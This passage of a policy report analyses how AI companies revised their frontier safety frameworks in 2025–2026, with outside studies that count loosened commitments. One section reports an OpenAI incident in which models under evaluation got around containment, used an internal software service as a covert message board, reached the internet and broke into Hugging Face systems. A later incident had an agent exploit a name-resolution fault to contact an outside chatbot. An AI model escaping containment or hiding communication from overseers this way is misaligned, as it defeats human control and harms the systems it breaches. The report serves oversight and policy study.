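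Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. In 2023 it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, models approached the thresholds without clearly crossing them. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

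The company also thought that the political climate had become less favorable, with governments now prioritizing competitiveness and growth. It doubted that it could meet the requirements for the higher safety levels on its own. For example, it quoted RAND, which considers SL5 security "currently not possible" and expects that companies will need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it wrote that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

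That last argument is a good one, because a company that quietly redefines a safety level until it can comply misleads the public more than one that openly drops the requirement. A promise that Anthropic expected to break under pressure would also have given people false confidence.

The other arguments are weaker. Uncertainty about thresholds makes it harder to convince outsiders, but it needn't stop a company from restraining itself. Under the burden of proof Anthropic adopted in 2024, uncertainty was enough to require stronger safeguards, which is why the company placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. RAND's remark about SL5 concerns the most demanding standard on its scale, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't keep a firm commitment to pause for the security levels it could reach.

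Anthropic's account of what had worked also supports keeping the old structure. It said the policy had made staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, which led to the classifiers that block help with weapons. In version 3.0, some of that pressure has to come from a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals. One goal is to find a way to attack Anthropic's own systems that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep central records of important development work and have AI search them for signs of misconduct by people or models. Anthropic will grade its progress publicly, but it does not consider the goals "hard commitments" and can still release its next model if it misses one.

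The timing is also open to objection. Anthropic wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels" so that it wouldn't have to do so in a crisis. But the advance commitment was meant to bind the company when stopping would be expensive, and Anthropic gave it up as that time approached.

In return, Anthropic accepted more scrutiny. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report that explains what its models can do, how they might cause harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The reports must also address any gaps between the company's own measures and those it recommends for the whole industry. No earlier version required Anthropic to disclose where it falls short of what it considers adequate safety.

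In some circumstances, outside experts must review a Risk Report. They will see a version with few or no redactions and publish a review of Anthropic's reasoning and decisions. By contrast, the annual outside check that the company agreed to in 2024 covered only procedure. The reviewers cannot stop a release. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that none of its models yet required such a review. It was running pilots in the meantime.

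Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July. Zhu traced 61 commitments from version 3.0 to version 3.1 and found five material changes, all visible in Anthropic's published redline.

### Meta, Microsoft and xAI in 2026

In 2025, Meta promised not to release a model at its "high" level until it had brought the rating down. Under its framework of 7 April 2026, it can deploy such a model with mitigations. Meta thereby adopted the approach of Anthropic and OpenAI, which release models above a threshold once they judge the safeguards sufficient.

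The change still loosens Meta's framework. Outsiders can easily check a ban on release, but the new rule depends on whether Meta's mitigations are good enough. The difference would be greatest for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards.

Microsoft's revision of February 2026 is the clearest case of a company lowering a promise to the legal minimum. In 2025 it had committed to discussing improvements to its framework every six months, but it moved to a yearly review to match regulation. A year is a long time in AI development, although a formal yearly assessment could be more thorough than two discussions, and six months gives little time to learn from a framework. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went from preliminary evidence that a model might have Critical cyber capability to a firm finding within weeks.

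xAI revised its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and again on 30 June 2026. It gave no account of either revision. The December text escaped the law's duty to justify changes, but the June text did not. If xAI made a material modification in June, it had until the end of July to publish its reasons.

### Separate documents for regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to the new laws by writing a second document. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53. In the announcement, Anthropic praised the law for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers both SB 53 and the EU code.

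Having two documents lets a company separate its legal duties from its voluntary promises. OpenAI wrote that its governance framework meets "baseline legal requirements", while its Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach and may go further. Companies would probably make fewer ambitious promises if breaking any of them could lead to a fine. California can fine a company for violating the framework it publishes under SB 53, but OpenAI has designated the governance framework for that purpose, so breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework would probably not count as a violation. SB 53 does, however, also forbid materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

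The two OpenAI documents differ in both directions.

| | Preparedness Framework 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Manipulation | Removed | Covered, but without defined levels |
| Loss of control | Mostly Research Categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
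| Model with the most dangerous cyber abilities | Development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Changes to the text | No deadline for an explanation | Changelog with justifications within 30 days |

The governance framework, the legal document, has a wider scope than the Preparedness Framework. It covers a cyberattack that cost $5 billion, which would fall far below the scale of harm in the Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI copied the Preparedness Framework's description of Critical cyber capability almost word for word into the governance framework's top tier without the commitment to halt development. Instead, it tied continued development to an acceptable level of risk in general terms, which leaves more room for judgement. The promise to halt, OpenAI's most demanding, therefore remained in the Preparedness Framework,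 the document that California is least able to enforce.

Because of the law, OpenAI's published risk management covers manipulation again, but without the tests and thresholds of 2023. No assessment result would oblige the company to withhold a persuasive model. OpenAI wrote that it was still in the early stages of deciding how to assess manipulation, and repeated that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand.

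Separate documents can also make revisions harder to follow. For the EU, OpenAI's governance framework serves as a public summary of its safety and security framework, so outsiders cannot check whether a revision has changed the full framework. Anthropic's compliance framework has an itemised changelog that describes four versions up to July 2026. But Zhu found that the three earlier texts were no longer on the site that hosts the framework, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. Anthropic's voluntary policy is easier to check because the company publishes redlines.

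GovAI's reviewer considered the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomed Google DeepMind's decision to keep everything in one framework. That decision exposes more of Google DeepMind's promises to enforcement, which gives the company a reason to word them cautiously. A single text is better for readers because it leaves no doubt about which promises count.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

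In July 2026, just over five weeks after OpenAI published its governance framework, an incident at the company showed how little either document covered. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible.

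日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's later safety measures, describes how the incident happened. The models wrote files to an internal service that staff used to fetch software components, and agents that should have been isolated from one another used those files as a message board. The models also reached the internet through this service. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

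The model that escaped was not being monitored. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said the company underestimated what the model could do. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability, but this model was being tested. The incident exposed the weakness of rules that apply only after a company has recognised a dangerous ability, because testing what a model can do may itself be dangerous.

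On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the breach and the preliminary evidence about Astra's cyber capability. OpenAI also made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most capable models. The monitors check every token (a small unit of text that a model processes) and should raise an alert within thirty minutes of worrying behaviour.

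There was also a dispute over who would apply OpenAI's framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed. The governance framework names the head of Preparedness among those who can propose revisions, so whether the team still exists affects how the framework works in practice as well as the company's reputation.

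On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Less than three weeks later, containment failed again when an agent in training used a fault in the system that translates internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within fifteen minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

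During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that the next set of rules should require companies to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Google DeepMind had required safety cases before release since February 2025. OpenAI's proposal would apply much earlier, during training, when both of the company's own incidents had occurred. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

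OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, is the fullest statement of the company's approach since the breach. OpenAI organises its safeguards around three stages in a model's life and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Containment and monitoring |
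| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse |

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and tests the barriers by having its strongest models try to break out. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order by cutting off the computing service the model runs on, so staff do not have to build a stopping mechanism into each experiment. The system directly addresses the delay in September.

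Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework is mostly about which abilities require which safeguards. The November document gives more attention to where a model runs and what it can access. OpenAI explained that models in research have not yet had their full safety training, and that researchers may run them on a much larger scale than customers do. In one project, OpenAI had 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A framework focused on release could miss much of the danger in such a project.

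These measures tightened OpenAI's practice considerably, but by early December 2026 the company did not appear to have published a successor to version 2 of its framework. Many of its new controls are therefore in announcements that it can change without following the framework's revision procedure. The oversight of each stage is also loosely worded. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises them.

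OpenAI's pauses also bear on Anthropic's argument that a company gains little by stopping alone. OpenAI stopped some of its work twice within two months, without waiting for its competitors, and used the time to repair its security. This shows that a short unilateral pause can be worthwhile when the danger comes from the company's own model, because that model is just as dangerous whether or not competitors pause. Pauses of about two weeks don't show that a company could sustain a year-long one.

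OpenAI still asked for common rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wanted developers to agree on a series of capability limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the limit or how a company would pass the check. It has also said it will work with other companies on industry standards "with or without government support".

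### Floor, ceiling or neither

At a minimum, the new laws require covered companies to have a framework, review it every year and explain changes to it. Before these laws, a company could choose not to publish a framework, and several signatories of the Seoul pledge had published none. The EU code also influenced which risks the frameworks cover, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI now include manipulation.

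The laws set much weaker minimum requirements for the substance of the frameworks. Anthropic could give up its unilateral pause and Meta could allow the release of "high" models because the laws largely leave each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 can hold a company to its published framework, but the company may revise that framework first, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification on time.

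Neither law stops a company from promising more than the minimum, but Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly reviews shows that a minimum can still lead a company to weaken a stronger promise. Once regulators have declared a yearly review sufficient, staff who want to keep a six-monthly one have to justify the extra work. By contrast, Google DeepMind's higher security standard and Anthropic's Risk Reports both go beyond what the law requires.

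A fine for breaking a published framework makes each promise in it more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to leave promises out of it. OpenAI's decision to keep its halt on Critical models out of its governance framework is consistent with that incentive, although the company hasn't given it as a reason. Regulators could weaken the incentive by specifying some consequences themselves, such as a halt when a company cannot contain a model. Leaving that promise out of a framework would then no longer reduce the company's exposure to fines.

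## What outside studies counted and scored

Most revisions loosened some promises and tightened others, so anyone who compares frameworks clause by clause can pick examples to suit a conclusion. Systematic counts make it harder to pick examples this way. Zhu recorded what happened to every commitment in a set of revisions and checked whether the companies had disclosed the changes. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the frameworks against risk management in older industries. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked a panel of experts to grade the frameworks.

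### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve companies, including files that a company had replaced without changing the version label. Seven of the companies had published at least two labelled versions. Their versions form 19 consecutive pairs, and Zhu's main analysis covers twelve of those pairs.

The study treats any statement from "we must" to "we may" as a commitment. For each commitment in the older text, Zhu looked for the passage on the same subject in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted commitments that appeared only in the newer text as additions. The coding produced 710 entries in total.

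For every material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

| Code | What a reader of the account learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Which commitment, or class of commitments, changed and in which direction | Meta listed the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
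| Partly announced | Which commitment or class changed, but not how | Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence", but not that reviews would become less frequent |
| Silent | Nothing that identifies the change | OpenAI did not list its weaker promise on outside access |

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
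- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's first revision, from version 1.0 to 2.0, contained 79 material changes. The company announced 35 of them, partly announced 32 and did not announce 12. Counting the partly announced changes as unannounced gives a strict rate of 56 per cent (44 of 79), and leaving them out gives a lenient rate of 15 per cent (12 of 79).

Even under the strict form, a change can count as announced if the company's account describes the class of commitments without naming each one. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to delete model weights that it could not secure. Zhu counts this as announced because the company wrote that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", although that passage does not mention deletion.

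### What the companies' accounts left out

Companies published an account of eight of the twelve traced revisions. Zhu found 392 material changes in those eight, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The share of changes left unannounced is 64 per cent if it includes the partly announced ones (the strict rate) and 30 per cent if it does not (the lenient rate). For the partly announced changes, about a third of the total, a reader would know roughly where to look but would have to compare the two texts to find out what had changed.

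The other four revisions were all xAI's. xAI disclosed the least of any company and published no account of these revisions, so they have no silent revision rate and are left out of the overall rates. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43 per cent.

The rates also depend on how finely the researcher divides the text, because someone who splits one promise into three can count one silent change as three. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

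Longer explanations did not always cover more of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but had only three separate items, and 67 per cent of the changes were silent on the strict reading. OpenAI listed twelve items in 2025, and 57 per cent of its changes were silent on the same reading. Across the eight revisions, this percentage tended to fall as the number of items rose (a correlation of −0.58). Its correlation with the number of words was weaker, at −0.24. Eight revisions are too few to establish either relationship.

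Itemised changelogs had a strict rate of 61 per cent, and prose announcements had a rate of 70 per cent. Zhu tested this difference by reassigning the two labels among the eight revisions in all 56 possible ways. The gap was at least as large as the real one in 13 per cent of the arrangements, so chance could easily explain it.

Disclosure also did not improve after California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three earlier revisions with an account and 67 per cent for the five later ones. These revisions came from different companies, so the comparison is weak evidence about the law's effect.

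Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and say whether it weakens or strengthens a commitment. A redline would show every edit, but readers might still struggle to interpret it. Anthropic never said whether two of the five material changes in its redline of version 3.1 weakened or strengthened the commitment.

### Three-quarters of the changes loosened a commitment

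Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75 per cent, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. No single company accounts for the result, since the share stays between 67 and 78 per cent whichever company is left out. The 230 include 54 mixed changes counted as weakenings, but the share is still 70 per cent without them.

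These percentages leave out 173 commitments that companies added. If the additions are included, loosening accounts for 230 of 479 changes, or 48 per cent. Citing the 75 per cent without mentioning the additions would be misleading, although not all of them are equal to the promises that companies gave up, because an addition can be as weak as a "may".

Zhu does not publish a separate total for the period between the Seoul pledge and the EU code, so the last row below was calculated for this report from the counts for each revision.

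| Revision | Loosened | Tightened | Added | Loosened, without additions | Loosened, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% | 59% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% | 71% |
| xAI draft, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| **Total** | **78** | **12** | **32** | **87%** | **64%** |

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore loosened existing commitments far more often than they tightened them. Mixed changes cannot explain this, because even if all 54 had occurred in these three revisions, 24 of the remaining 36 changes would still have loosened commitments.

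Some of the most important improvements in these revisions are probably counted as additions, which helps explain why the column of tightened commitments is so short. For example, when Anthropic introduced an annual outside check of its procedures in October 2024, it had no earlier commitment of that kind to tighten.

The sum also omits Anthropic's versions 2.1 and 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 2.0, which Zhu did not trace. Google DeepMind's revision was the most evenly balanced of the period's larger rewrites, so including it would probably lower the share of loosenings. It could hardly reverse the result, because the study identified only 33 commitments in version 2.0. If Google DeepMind had tightened every one of them, 63 per cent of the changes would still be loosenings. Even then, Anthropic's two smaller revisions would have to contain dozens of tightenings to make up the difference.

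First frameworks affect the result much more. The sum excludes them because they are not revisions, although most of the companies with a framework published their first one during this period. Zhu counted 148 commitments in the original texts from Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Naver. If these count as additions, loosening falls to 78 of 270 changes, or 29 per cent. The 148 include many weak promises, and xAI's draft applied only to future models. The 87 per cent figure thus covers only changes to existing promises, while the 29 per cent figure also reflects how many companies were making such promises for the first time.

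All these figures give every change the same weight, so a promise to keep usage logs for 30 days counts as much as a promise to stop training a dangerous model. Nobody has published a weighting to correct for this, and any weighting would need a judgement about which promises matter most.

### Whether loosened promises were harder to spot

Zhu reports that 70 per cent of the loosened commitments were silent on the strict reading, compared with 52 per cent of the tightened ones. On the lenient reading, Zhu's figures are 33 and 30 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

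| How the company reported the change | Loosened | Tightened |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 57 (30%) | 26 (48%) |
| Partly announced | 69 (37%) | 12 (22%) |
| Silent | 61 (33%) | 16 (30%) |
| **Total** | **187** | **54** |

Companies did not mention loosened and tightened commitments at almost the same rate. When they did mention a change, they were more likely to be vague if it loosened a commitment. The strict rate shows a gap between the two kinds of change because it counts vague mentions as silence, which the lenient rate does not.

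Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. One is that the people who write a changelog record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest. This would produce omissions, but no particular tendency to omit loosenings. The other is that organisations display what reflects well on them and say less about what does not. Zhu thinks the results fit the second explanation better, but does not accuse any company of intent. The table supports that view only for vague wording, since outright omissions were about equally common for loosenings and tightenings.

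The pattern did not appear before the EU code. Across the Anthropic and OpenAI revisions, 40 of 77 loosened commitments (52 per cent) were silent on the strict reading, compared with 7 of 12 tightened ones (58 per cent). Twelve tightenings are too few to show that the pattern had reversed, but the data do not support the claim that companies were hiding loosenings more than tightenings in this period.

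The statistical evidence for the overall gap is also weaker than Zhu's p-value of 0.022 suggests. Zhu cautions that the test overstates precision because it treats each change as independent, although changes in the same revision share an author and a changelog. The gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions with an account, but several of these contain only two to four tightenings.

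### Claude as the coder

A Claude model did the first round of coding. Zhu then decided 244 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Three further runs of the same model produced disagreements on 249 entries. Zhu re-examined these and had fresh copies of the model code them again without access to the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

No other person coded the texts independently. Zhu also wrote the rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disagreements, so agreement between the models shows that they applied the rules consistently, not that the rules were right. Anthropic makes Claude, and its framework makes up more of the material than any other company's. Zhu's checks measured only how much the coders agreed, so they could not show whether the models favoured Anthropic.

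The coders agreed well on what had happened to a commitment but poorly on whether the company had announced the change. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Compared with Zhu's codes, the two other Claude models each scored 0.92 on what had happened to a commitment. On whether the change was announced, they scored 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced, and that distinction produces the gap between 70 and 52 per cent.

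The re-examination also cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent, because Zhu moved many silent changes to the partly announced group. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, and the share of loosenings from 77 to 75 per cent. The finding that companies mostly loosened their existing commitments is therefore much firmer than any exact figure for how much they left unannounced.

### SaferAI's scores

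In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI. They measured how close each framework came to the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and did not compare versions. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups and scored each criterion from 0 (no mention) to 100 per cent (an exemplary provision). Commitments worded with "will" scored higher than those worded with "may".

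| Company | Overall | Strongest group | Weakest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Governance (49%) | Analysing risks (21%) |
| OpenAI | 33% | Treating risks (38%) | Analysing risks (28%) |
| G42 | 24% | Governance (38%) | Identifying risks (17%) |
| Meta | 21% | Analysing risks (27%) | Governance (15%) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Treating risks (27%) | Governance (12%) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Treating risks (28%) | Identifying risks (7%) |
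| Amazon | 18% | Treating risks (23%) | Identifying risks (11%) |
| xAI | 16% | Identifying risks (22%) | Treating risks (5%) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Governance (23%) | Analysing risks (11%) |
| Magic | 11% | Analysing risks (14%) | Treating risks (8%) |
| Naver | 10% | Governance (18%) | Identifying and analysing risks (7% each) |
| Cohere | 8% | Treating risks (12%) | Analysing risks (5%) |
| **Median** | **18%** | **Treating risks (21%)** | **Identifying risks (16%)** |
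| **Best practices combined** | **54%** | **Governance (75%)** | **Analysing risks (39%)** |

For the last row, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all the top-scoring provisions would score 54 per cent, three times the median. This is good evidence against the claim that stronger commitments are impractical, since at least one company has already made each of them. The evidence is weaker where the top-scoring company doesn't build the most advanced models, because an ambitious promise is easier to make if the company is unlikely to have to keep it. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

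Even a framework with all the best provisions might not keep people safe. Alaga and colleagues point out that the ideal framework might prohibit training frontier models until developers could formally verify that the models are safe, a requirement far beyond industry practice.

Governance had the widest gap between the median score (20 per cent) and the score for the best provisions combined (75 per cent). Companies could borrow risk committees, risk officers and internal audits from banking or nuclear power, but most had not. In risk analysis, even the best provisions combined scored only 39 per cent, so companies may have to invent new methods. No company stated the probability of severe harm it would accept, and none set a measurable target for its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

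Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. A company could get credit for a precise threshold that it had set too high. They also relied on published text, so they could not tell whether a company did more or less than it had promised. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

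### How revisions moved the scores

xAI revised its framework in August 2025 and Google DeepMind revised its own that September, while SaferAI was still assessing them. Stelling and colleagues then lowered some of both companies' scores. xAI's scores fell on outside testing, audits and sharing information with authorities, partly because it had promised in February to notify law enforcement "immediately" but wrote in August that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind's scores fell because its thresholds and monitoring were vaguer and it no longer named the councils that reviewed its decisions.

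The study lists only changes that lowered a score. It does not weigh these against Google DeepMind's wider safety case requirement, which tightened the framework in the same revision. It also does not give either company's total score before and after the revisions. It therefore shows that revisions weakened particular provisions, but not whether either framework became worse overall.

xAI's February draft set specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. The draft was not binding, so xAI did not breach it, but someone who read only the August text would not know that Grok 4 had exceeded a limit the company once proposed.

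Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10 per cent. OpenAI would probably have scored higher before it dropped the commitment on unknown risks in the Beta version of its framework.

SaferAI had already lowered its rating of Anthropic in response to the company's October 2024 rewrite. It objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions, so outsiders had to trust the company's judgement. This was a fair description of many of the changes. But Anthropic also tightened the burden of proof in the same revision, and a method that rewards precision is less suited to measuring that change.

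That earlier rating is not comparable with Anthropic's 34 per cent, which applies to version 2.2, because part of the difference between them would reflect what material each study considered. In 2024, SaferAI considered everything a company had published, including research papers and system cards. Stelling and colleagues later considered only the frameworks, because companies publish very different amounts of other material.

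### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covers a wider range of company behaviour, with safety frameworks as one of six areas. Reviewers grade each company from A to F in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averages the grades. The table compares the framework grades in this edition with those in the next, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

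| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Framework revision between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Versions 3.0 to 3.3 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | None, but a separate governance framework |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Version 3.1 |
| Meta | D+ | C− | Version 2 |
| xAI | D+ | D | December 2025 text |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D− | D− | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− | No framework |
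| DeepSeek | F | F | No framework |
| Mistral | Not included | F | No framework |

The grades did not track whether companies loosened or tightened their frameworks. Anthropic's grade rose after it gave up its unilateral pause, although the Future of Life Institute urged it in the same edition to reverse that decision. Google DeepMind's grade fell after version 3.1, one of the few revisions in which Zhu counted more tightenings than loosenings. Alibaba Cloud's grade improved although it still had no framework, and the institute explained that this rating mostly reflected Chinese regulation.

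Small differences in score can also change a grade. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 boundary. Two of the eight reviewers also left the panel, and one new reviewer joined. The four framework indicators stayed the same, and the two indicators the institute added in 2026 concerned current harms, so they should not have affected these grades directly.

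Comparisons over a longer period are harder. The first edition, in 2024, had seven reviewers and six companies. The second, in July 2025, had six reviewers and seven companies, and by July 2026 there were seven reviewers and nine companies. With panels this small, changing one or two reviewers can affect the comparison as much as a modest change in a framework.

The reviewers' written comments are more useful than the grades for following the revisions, because a letter grade for a whole document can't show the direction of change. In the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases making them depend on competitors. The reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

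### Low scores, weakened clauses and silent changes

A low score means that a framework falls short of an outside standard at one moment. Cohere's framework had the lowest score in SaferAI's study because it was thin from the start. Cohere had published only one version, so it had not weakened a clause or concealed a change.

A company can also weaken a commitment and still receive full marks. Anthropic scored 100 per cent for the frequency of its tests because only its framework, version 2.2, specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power. Stelling and colleagues were right that this was more precise than other companies' schedules, but Anthropic had extended the interval to six months from the three it promised in 2023.

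A new provision may outweigh the loss of an important one in the total score. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, a company that dropped its promise to halt development, and so fell from 50 per cent to zero on that criterion, would lose about 0.8 points overall. If it also introduced an outside review and rose from zero to 75 per cent on that criterion, it would gain about 1.2 points, so its total would rise.

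Whether a company disclosed a change is separate from what the change did. In 2026, Meta loosened its framework by ending its ban on releasing "high" models, and it listed the change openly. In March 2025, it had made a change that probably tightened the same ban, but published no explanation. The 2026 change matters more to someone worried about dangerous releases, while the 2025 change makes it harder for an auditor to establish what Meta had promised on a given date.
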